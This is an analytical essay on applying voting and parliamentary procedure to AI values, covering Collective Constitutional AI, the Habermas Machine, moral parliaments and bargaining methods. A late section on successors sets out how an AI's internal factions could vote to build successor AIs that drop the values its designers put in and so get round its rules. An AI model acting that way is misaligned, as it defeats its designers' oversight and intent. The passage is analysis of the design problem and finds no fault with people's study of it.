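People can vote on the principles that should govern responses instead of on the responses themselves. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, the developer writes a list of principles (a constitution), and an AI system uses it to compare responses. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that this is more transparent than RLHF because the public can read and debate the principles.

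The developer usually chooses the principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) asked the public instead. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, though they screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers wrote the first 21 statements. Each participant had to vote on at least 30 before adding any, which reduced repetition and nonsense.

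Participants cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements, which the researchers cut to 275 by removing duplicates and statements that were offensive, irrelevant or impossible to follow. Software then sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other group that agreed. They kept the statements with the highest products until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at a product of 0.723.

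The cut-off was much stricter than a simple majority, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule. A statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other, and it had to reach about 0.723. At least 72.3 per cent of each group therefore had to agree, and a statement with the support of 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other would just miss, with a score of 0.72. The process did resemble majority rule in one respect, because a minority too small to form its own group could still lose every vote. The number of ideas in the company's existing document determined the cut-off, and nobody asked the participants how much agreement a principle should need.

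The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in the constitution they used:

| | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
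| School mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating, relative to an existing model | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |

The model with the public constitution also showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. Public input therefore reduced the model's ability little or not at all. It is harder to tell whether the public got what it asked for, because Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely a model follows its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had still not investigated how closely such models follow any particular principle.

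The participants also voted on each principle separately, and Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve conflicts. The high cut-off offers some protection against contradictions, as a threshold above two thirds did for the three-party budget. However, each person here voted on only about 34 statements. Principles that don't contradict each other can also still conflict in use. One principle was to choose the friendliest response and another was to choose the most objective, and these may differ when a user has a bad business plan.

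OpenAI funded similar experiments in 2023, when its Democratic Inputs programme paid ten teams to design ways for the public to take part in decisions about AI. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, interviewed some of the teams and found that the projects shared several rarely stated assumptions. The paper recommends looking for other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry.

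### The Habermas Machine

The participants in Collective Constitutional AI could read one another's statements but not answer them. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested a process with some back-and-forth. The system it tested, the Habermas Machine, is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people would reach agreement under ideal conditions of debate.

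About five people each privately write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafts many statements that the group might endorse, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The machine combines the predicted rankings by the Schulze method, a Condorcet method in which near-identical statements don't split the vote. The members rank the best drafts themselves, and each writes a private criticism of the winner. The machine drafts revised statements in the same way, the members rank those, and then they choose between the two winners.

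The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In 75 groups, a human mediator competed with the machine, and members preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. The researchers had picked the human mediators at random from ordinary participants, trained them and offered them a bonus, so the result does not show that the machine would beat a professional. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and better at expressing the majority's view, but saw no significant difference in whether the statements included the minority's view.

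The criticism stage made a difference. Members of three further sets of groups preferred the revised statement 64 to 68 per cent of the time. They may have preferred it only because of the effort they had put in, so Tessler and colleagues ran another test in which a version of the machine that had not seen the criticisms wrote some of the revised statements. Members ranked those statements lower.

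People also agreed more about the question itself afterwards, which did not happen when they exchanged opinions without the machine. In deliberative polls, by contrast, agreement on a first choice fell slightly on average. The two findings are not directly comparable, because Tessler and colleagues measured how evenly a group split for and against one position. By that measure, a group split four to one is less divided than a group split three to two. Support for the majority's position grew, so groups may have become less divided partly because minority members gave way.

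*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, a later essay about the system, reports that the simulated election contributed most to the system's success. An earlier version added up predicted levels of approval instead of combining rankings. The essay warns that adding up approval requires comparing the strength of different people's preferences and may reward exaggeration. It also says the revised statements tended to give minority views more than their proportional weight. But the predicted votes may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or find it hard to explain their views, which would give them less influence on which drafts the group sees.

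*Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships in a debate. Members of a Habermas Machine group never speak to each other, so they cannot question a claim, make a bargain or learn to trust an opponent.

### Which parliamentary features each process has

All three processes count votes, but each leaves out different parts of parliamentary procedure:

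| | RLHF | Collective Constitutional AI | Habermas Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the options | the language model | participants and researchers | the machine, from members' opinions |
| Debate | none | none | private criticism, no direct replies |
| Amendments | none | researchers edit statements | the machine revises the text |
| What people vote on | pairs of responses | one statement at a time | several complete statements |
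| Vote on the final text | no | no | yes, against the earlier version |

Of these training methods, RLHF is the least like a parliament. Its comparisons are similar to the pairwise votes of the amendment procedure, but a response does not have to win one comparison to be included in the next. The penalty for change favours the model's earlier behaviour, which makes that behaviour somewhat like a status quo. However, the developer sets the strength of this penalty, whereas a parliament keeps the status quo whenever a proposal lacks a majority.

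Collective Constitutional AI let participants make proposals, which is the best check on an agenda setter. But they could not amend one another's proposals, and they never voted on the constitution as a whole, even though a majority can accept each of several principles and still dislike the complete list.

The Habermas Machine comes closest to parliamentary procedure, since members respond to a draft and then vote on a revised text, but they cannot put their own wording to a vote. The machine controls which criticisms are adopted and which drafts members see, so it has much of the power of a committee chair. Its statements are not binding, and members have less to gain from misreporting their views than legislators do.

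In all three, the organisers hold most of the agenda power because they choose the prompts or questions and decide when the process ends. Members of a parliament who discover that two of their laws conflict can change one, but the 1,002 participants in Collective Constitutional AI had no further say by the time the model had to choose between a friendly answer and an objective one.

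## Specifying a parliament as a decision procedure for an AI

Telling an AI system to "decide as a parliament would" could mean three things. The AI could obey real parliaments. It could take its values from a group of people who vote on them, as in Collective Constitutional AI. Or it could make each decision by simulating a parliament whose members represent different moral views.

An AI that obeys real parliaments doesn't need a voting rule of its own, because the legislature has already used one. But laws leave most questions open, such as whether to be friendly or objective about a bad business plan, and different countries have conflicting laws. Even a single legislature can contradict itself, as the three parties did over their budget.

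An AI that takes its values from a vote has more guidance, but voters can't foresee every choice it will face. When two of the voters' principles conflict, the AI has to resolve the conflict itself, and it could convene a simulated parliament each time to do so.

### Delegates for moral theories

Philosophers developed the simulated parliament as advice for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) gives the example of an action that adds 5 units to total happiness but lowers average happiness by 2. Someone who is unsure whether the total or the average matters has no obvious way to weigh the gain against the loss.

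Bostrom, working with Toby Ord, proposed that a person unsure which moral theory is right imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates. The number of delegates is proportional to the person's credence in the theory, or how probable the person thinks it is. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the delegates decide. Bostrom called this a kind of metaphor and did not think it was exactly correct.

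Under ordinary majority rule, a theory with 51 per cent of the delegates would win every vote. To prevent this, Bostrom has the delegates believe that a lottery will decide, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. A majority then has a reason to bargain even with a small minority, because every vote for another option lowers the majority's chance of winning. In fact the option with the most votes always wins, so the person never ends up with something that only 2 per cent of the delegates supported.

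In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) call the lottery proportional chances voting. It works like a random dictatorship, except that the delegates bargain before voting, so many of them may vote for a compromise.

Bostrom describes someone with 90 per cent credence in egoism and 10 per cent in total utilitarianism. The utilitarian delegates could give up their influence on most questions in return for support on the one they care about most. The person might then donate part of their income to research on preventing human extinction and otherwise live selfishly.

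It may be hard to keep the real voting rule hidden from an AI's delegates. Newberry and Ord accept that real legislators would eventually see through the deception, but note that we can stipulate that imaginary ones don't. If the delegates were AI models trained on the results of earlier votes, they could learn that the most popular option always wins, and a majority would then have no reason to bargain.

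### Kira's dinner

Newberry and Ord compare the parliament with three other methods in a case about dinner. Kira can order pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry, and would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She divides her credence among four views. Human Welfare counts only the welfare of humans, Vertebrate Welfare also counts pigs but not clams, and Animal Welfare counts all animals. Under No Pork, eating pork is always wrong.

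| | Credence | Pork pie | Linguine with clams | Lentil curry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare | 40% | permissible | wrong | wrong |
| Vertebrate Welfare | 30% | wrong | permissible | wrong |
| Animal Welfare | 10% | wrong | wrong | permissible |
| No Pork | 20% | wrong | permissible | permissible |
| Total credence that it is permissible | | 40% | 50% | 30% |

If Kira follows her favourite theory, she orders the pork pie, although she is 60 per cent sure that this is wrong. The result also depends on how finely she divides the theories. Someone with 10 per cent credence in egoism and 90 per cent in utilitarianism would have to follow egoism if they divided utilitarianism into ten equally likely versions, because each would have only 9 per cent.

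If she instead chooses the option most likely to be permissible, she orders the linguine. Her choice no longer depends on how she divides up the theories, but it also doesn't depend on the stakes, so choosing a slightly less enjoyable meal counts as just as wrong as killing an animal for no good reason.

Maximising expected choice-worthiness takes the stakes into account. Kira scores each option by how strongly each theory supports it, then averages the scores, weighted by her credences. Newberry and Ord don't give any scores, but the following ones fit the case:

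| | Human Welfare | Vertebrate Welfare | Animal Welfare | No Pork | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | 2 | −20 | −20 | −100 | −27.2 |
| Linguine with clams | 1 | 1 | −15 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Lentil curry | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lentil curry wins, which is the result Newberry and Ord consider plausible. But if Animal Welfare gave the linguine −5 instead of −15, the linguine would average 0.2 and win. So the answer depends on comparing the suffering of clams according to one theory with Kira's enjoyment according to another, and philosophers have no agreed way to do this. It is even less clear what number to give an absolute ban on pork.

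High stakes can also overwhelm low credence, a problem known as fanaticism. If Kira gave even a tiny credence to the view that killing an insect by accident is as bad as killing a person, that view could determine most of what she does.

In the parliament, the four theories have 40, 30, 10 and 20 delegates. Newberry and Ord expect it to choose the lentil curry, because most delegates strongly oppose the pork pie, the Animal Welfare delegates strongly oppose the linguine, and nobody strongly opposes the curry. However, the curry is the last choice of the 40 Human Welfare delegates, so they gain nothing by voting for it unless they get something in return. The result depends on which deals the delegates make:

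| What the delegates do | Pork pie | Linguine | Curry | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deals, and No Pork votes for the linguine | 40 | 50 | 10 | linguine |
| Animal Welfare persuades No Pork to vote for the curry | 40 | 30 | 30 | pork pie |
| Human Welfare gives up the pork pie for support on another question, and everyone agrees on the curry | 0 | 0 | 100 | curry |

The No Pork delegates have no reason to refuse the deal in the second row. They believe a lottery will choose the meal, so they think the pork pie has a 40 per cent chance whichever other dish they vote for. But when they split their votes, the pork pie wins, even though 60 of the 100 delegates consider it wrong. The false belief that encourages delegates to compromise can therefore also lead them to split their votes.

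Newberry and Ord's result is most plausible if the delegates are also deciding something else. For example, the Human Welfare delegates might give up the pork pie in exchange for a larger donation to a hospital.

The parliament avoids fanaticism because a theory's number of delegates depends only on Kira's credence in it. A theory's delegates can concentrate their influence on the questions they consider most important, but they can't gain more influence by treating every question as extremely important.

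### Intransitive choices

The most serious theoretical objection is that the parliament's choices can be intransitive. If three theories each have a third of the delegates and their rankings form a Condorcet cycle, the parliament chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. An AI that started with A would swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. It might pay a little for each swap and end up with A again but less money.

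Newberry and Ord accept that this is a major defect but think it is nearly unavoidable for any method that avoids fanaticism. They cite a 2013 result by Beckstead that every way of handling uncertainty about facts is intransitive, reckless about tiny chances of enormous gains, or too timid to take even very good gambles. This is a reasonable defence of the parliament against its main rival, expected choice-worthiness, but an AI whose choices can form a cycle would still be easy to exploit.

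### Narrow and broad decisions

The parliament also has to decide how much to settle at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe Jenny, who faces two separate choices. She must either kill one person or let two die, and she must give a million dollars either to preventing human extinction or to helping local homeless people. Her credence is split equally between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Each cell gives the value of a combination according to utilitarianism, followed by its value according to common sense:

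| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent extinction | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help the homeless | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny considers each choice separately, the two theories disagree and have equal weight, so the best she can do is toss a coin each time. The average value is 0 according to both theories. If she considers the choices together, she can follow common sense on the killing and utilitarianism on the money, which has a value of 9 according to both.

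Deciding questions separately can therefore produce a result that every theory considers worse than another available one. Combining all the decisions of a lifetime would solve this problem, but nobody could work out what the parliament would decide. Newberry and Ord suggest using common sense, and holding a parliament for choices that have clear options and matter morally. That may be enough for a person, who faces only a few such choices a year. A chatbot that answers millions of people would need an explicit rule for which questions to combine. Whoever wrote that rule would have some of an agenda setter's power, because the rule determines which deals are possible.

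### No agreed model

People who treat moral uncertainty the same way as uncertainty about facts can use expected utility theory, which most decision theorists accept. There is no comparable agreement about how to run a parliament. Newberry and Ord say that specifying one completely might be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government, though they consider this a challenge, not a fatal objection.

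They also suggest that the other three methods from Kira's dinner can be recast as parliaments. Following a favourite theory amounts to giving the largest party absolute power. Choosing the option most likely to be permissible amounts to approval voting without deals. Maximising expected choice-worthiness amounts to a vote, also without deals, in which delegates score every option and the highest total wins.

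This is useful for comparing the methods, but it also shows that an instruction to decide as a parliament would leaves much unspecified, since at least three different dinners are compatible with it.

### Bargaining instead of voting

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt drop the voting and let the theories only bargain. They use a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, adapted for unequal credences. With two theories, the agent chooses the option that maximises

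(u₁ − d₁)^(p₁) × (u₂ − d₂)^(p₂),

where u is the option's value according to a theory, p is the credence in that theory, and d is the value of the disagreement point, which is what happens if the theories fail to agree.

Multiplying all of one theory's values by ten doesn't change which option wins, so the method doesn't require comparing values across theories. Splitting a theory into two identical versions makes no difference either, because x^(0.2) × x^(0.3) = x^(0.5). However, each theory must have numerical values that obey expected utility theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't know how to include theories that lack such values, such as those with intransitive rankings.

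The main difficulty is choosing the disagreement point. Theories don't literally bargain, so there is no fact about what would happen if bargaining failed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several possibilities, including doing nothing, a lottery that selects each theory's preferred option with a probability equal to the credence in that theory, and a point that assigns each theory its worst available value.

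Their example of a grant-maker called Abdullah helps to show how much this matters. He is unsure whether only humans count morally or all sentient animals do, and he receives four applications. Suppose he considers the two views equally likely and sets the disagreement point at the worst value on the list for each view. With equal credences, he can simply multiply the two gains:

| Application | Value if all animals count | Value if only humans count | Product without the rat study | Product with the rat study |
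|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 | 0 × 10 = 0 | 60 × 10 = 600 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 | 10 × 0 = 0 | 70 × 0 = 0 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 | 5 × 9 = 45 | 65 × 9 = 585 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 | – | 0 × 0 = 0 |

Without the rat study, Abdullah funds the eradication of the disease. When somebody submits the rat study, which no theory favours, he switches to the cash. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest preventing this switch by leaving out any option that is worse than another according to at least one theory and better according to none.

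*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) proposes a different disagreement point. Each theory owns a share of the agent's resources proportional to the agent's credence in it, and spends that share as it prefers unless the theories make a deal.

In one example, Jane is equally unsure whether it is good or bad to create happy people. Giving all her savings to a fertility charity is worth 10 on one view and −10 on the other, and the values are reversed for a contraception charity. Giving them all to buy malaria nets is worth 3 on both views. If Jane spent half her savings according to each view, the two donations would cancel out and the total value would be 0. Spending everything on nets is therefore better on both views.

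This disagreement point makes sense for money but not for choices that can't be divided. As Kaczmarek and colleagues say, nobody can push 10 per cent of a man in front of a trolley. A chatbot answering a single question has no obvious resources to share out either.

Even when money is available, Nash's rule treats dividing it the same as gambling with it if the value of each cause is proportional to the money it gets. A 60:40 split between two causes is then no better than a 60:40 lottery for the whole sum. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like to divide their donations would be just as happy with the lottery.

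The 2019 draft of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) tentatively concludes that bargaining is worse than at least one version of expected choice-worthiness, which puts the theories on a common scale by equalising how widely their scores vary. The published version leaves open which is better.

### Whose views count

An AI's designer would have to decide who or what the delegates represent before any parliament could meet. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, divides the task of giving an AI a society's values into three decisions: standing (whose values count), measurement (how to find out what those values are), and aggregation (how to combine them).

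Baum describes a self-driving car that learns to drive from its passengers, who may prefer to go fast even though almost everyone else would be better off if the car used less energy. Only the passengers have standing, meaning that only their preferences count. Children are another difficult case, because about a quarter of the world's population is under 15. So are animals and future generations, who can't vote. AI systems might one day deserve standing too, but they are easy to copy, so they could outvote everyone else.

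The method of measuring preferences can also change the result. An environmentalist may drive fast but believe that people should drive slowly, so a self-driving car would speed if it copied her driving but not if it followed her stated beliefs. In 41 studies of how much people discount the future, the annual rates ranged from −6 per cent, which makes the future more important than the present, to infinity, which makes it worthless.

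Some researchers propose that an AI work out what people would want if they were wiser and better informed. Baum replies that careful reflection doesn't always lead to better values. The philosopher David Benatar, for example, reasoned his way to the view that it is wrong to have children.

Designers can't leave these decisions to the AI, because any process it used to decide whose views count would already have to count somebody's views. Baum compares this to women's suffrage, which women in the United States and elsewhere first gained through the votes of men.

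A parliament of moral theories still has the problem, because somebody has to list the theories and set the credences. These could come from the developer, a survey of the public or the AI's own judgment. A survey would raise all of Baum's questions again. The parliament does help with one difficulty of aggregation. If one person believes that nothing justifies heavy pollution and another that nothing justifies restricting drivers, an AI that adds up the strength of their views may face two infinite values. In the parliament, neither view gets extra delegates for being absolute.

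*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) describes how people could manipulate each of the three decisions. A designer could give standing only to allies, ask loaded questions, or group people so that opponents always lose, as in gerrymandering. If the AI follows the combined values of everyone alive, others could change the population itself, for example by killing people who disagree with them. The designer therefore needs a standard for ruling out such manipulation, and that standard can't come from the vote.

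### The remaining rules

The number of seats affects which theories are represented. With 100 delegates, a theory with a credence of 0.3 per cent gets no seat unless the designer rounds up. A larger parliament avoids this but adds more minor theories to the bargaining the AI has to work through. Excluding theories below a minimum credence would be simpler, but people could then remove a view by splitting it into versions that all fall below the minimum.

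The AI also needs a source of options. Newberry and Ord let delegates introduce new ones while they bargain, which limits the power of whoever writes the original list. In a language model, this could produce hundreds of slightly different answers. If the option with the most votes wins, the most popular idea could lose because its supporters split their votes among versions of it. The AI could instead compare options in pairs, but if there is a majority cycle, the order of the votes could decide the winner.

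Threats are a danger in any system that lets delegates bargain. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods* asks whether theories should be able to extort concessions from one another and, if not, how to formally prohibit extortion.

A simple example shows what is at stake. Suppose an AI has £100 to divide between fighting poverty, which one theory with 60 per cent credence cares about, and helping animals, which another theory with 40 per cent cares about. Each theory values only the money that goes to its own cause. Nash's rule gives each theory its value at the disagreement point and divides the rest 60 to 40:

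| If the theories fail to agree | Poverty | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Neither cause gets anything | £60 | £40 |
| Poverty gets £50, animals get nothing | £80 | £20 |
| Animals get £50, poverty gets nothing | £30 | £70 |
| The AI harms animals as much as £50 would help them | £90 | £10 |

In the last row, the delegates for fighting poverty gain £30 by threatening to do something they don't want. A rule against threats would have to distinguish such a threat from an ordinary refusal to cooperate. One possible rule would let delegates threaten only what their theory would recommend if the other theories didn't exist.

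The same table shows why the default matters. Doing nothing may be neutral for a chatbot that can't decide how to word a poem, but it isn't for a self-driving car in the middle of a junction. An AI could instead refer the decision to a person when its delegates disagree, but this works only if somebody is available in time. Referring decisions would also give an advantage to any theory whose delegates expected that person to take their side.

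### Changing the rules and building a successor

Riker's objection to stable legislatures applies here too, because a majority that dislikes the rules may try to change them. Real assemblies often require more than a simple majority to change their rules. An AI's parliament would need similar protection, but the AI might still be able to get around the rules by building another AI.

Suppose an AI combines several value systems by something like a vote, and considers building a more powerful successor that includes only some of them. Each value system has a reason to base its vote on whether the successor would include it. If those included outvote the rest, the successor will lack some of the values that the designers put in the original AI. One participant in an online discussion of Bostrom's model reported that two workshops had failed to solve this problem.

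Suppose value systems A, B and C have 40, 35 and 25 per cent of the seats. A and B could vote to build a successor without C. A would then have 53 per cent of the seats in the successor and could vote to build another successor without B, leaving an AI with only A's values.

If B's delegates look ahead, they will refuse a deal with A against C, because A would then have the majority. C's delegates have the same reason to refuse a deal with B against A, which would give B the majority. Foresight can therefore prevent these deals, but it can't protect B and C if A starts with 51 per cent and the option with the most votes wins.

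A rule that seats can never change, in the AI or any successor, would prevent all this. But it would also stop the AI from learning, because its credences should change when it finds good arguments or evidence. If seats could change with credences, every group of delegates would have a reason to justify taking more seats by claiming that the AI had learned something. Requiring approval from people outside the AI would make this harder, but the AI's parliament would then no longer decide everything by itself.

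### Automated Parliaments

*Automated Parliaments* (Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler, 2023) describes a parliament for language models. Its three delegates represent deontology (which judges actions by moral rules), utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Each delegate has a generator that writes an answer, a modifier that edits the other delegates' answers, and an evaluator that scores answers from 0 to 1 by how well they fit the delegate's theory.

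In their example, twenty people on a desert island have too little food. The deontologist's generator proposes equal shares. The utilitarian's modifier changes this to shares in proportion to the calories each person says they need. The virtue ethicist's modifier then adds that nobody should lie about their needs. The other two answers go through the same process. Each theory's scores are weighted by credence, and the answer with the highest total wins.

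The training rewards a modifier for edits that fit its own theory and for edits that score well with all three evaluators. The modifier also gets a bonus for producing the leading answer, but only if its own evaluator scores that answer highly enough. Without this condition, a modifier could do well by writing whatever the other evaluators liked.

Ouwerx and colleagues considered allowing the modifiers only to add text, much as some motions to amend only insert words. This would stop the modifiers from deleting an answer and starting again, but it could produce contradictions. For example, a deontologist can't fix "sacrifice one person to save five" by adding a sentence. Ouwerx and colleagues therefore recommended allowing any change.

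In the paper's procedure, the evaluators' scores decide the outcome and there are no votes to trade, although the paper says the delegates believe proportional chances voting will decide. Choosing the answer with the highest weighted total is a form of expected choice-worthiness with every theory scored from 0 to 1, so it depends on comparisons between theories, which the moral parliament was supposed to avoid.

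Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the evaluators. They gave Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 answers to moral questions, each with three scores chosen by people, and asked them to score another 20. For comparison, they asked the same systems for a single score per answer, without giving examples. The table shows the sum of the squared differences from the human scores, so lower is better:

| | Claude | Bard | ChatGPT |
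|---|---|---|---|
| One score for all three theories, no examples | 4.60 | 12.23 | 10.6 |
| A score for each theory, with examples | 2.98 | 3.39 | 3.78 |

The average improvement was 57.3 per cent, but the comparison was unfair to systems that gave a single score. For example, the answer that lying isn't okay even when nobody gets hurt had human scores of 1, 0.1 and 0.8. Even the best possible single score, about 0.63, adds 0.45 to the total error. The systems that gave three scores could avoid this error, and they had also seen 40 examples. The test suggests that language models can imitate people's judgments about what each theory recommends. It doesn't show whether delegates would reach good compromises, because no generators or modifiers took part.

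Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has built software for a narrower task, the Moral Parliament Tool, which helps people divide money between charitable projects when they are unsure which moral view is right. This task avoids some of the hardest parts of the specification. Nobody has to draft the options, because they are all the possible ways to divide the money, down to a certain level of detail, and the user supplies the credences. The user still has to choose between several methods of voting and bargaining.
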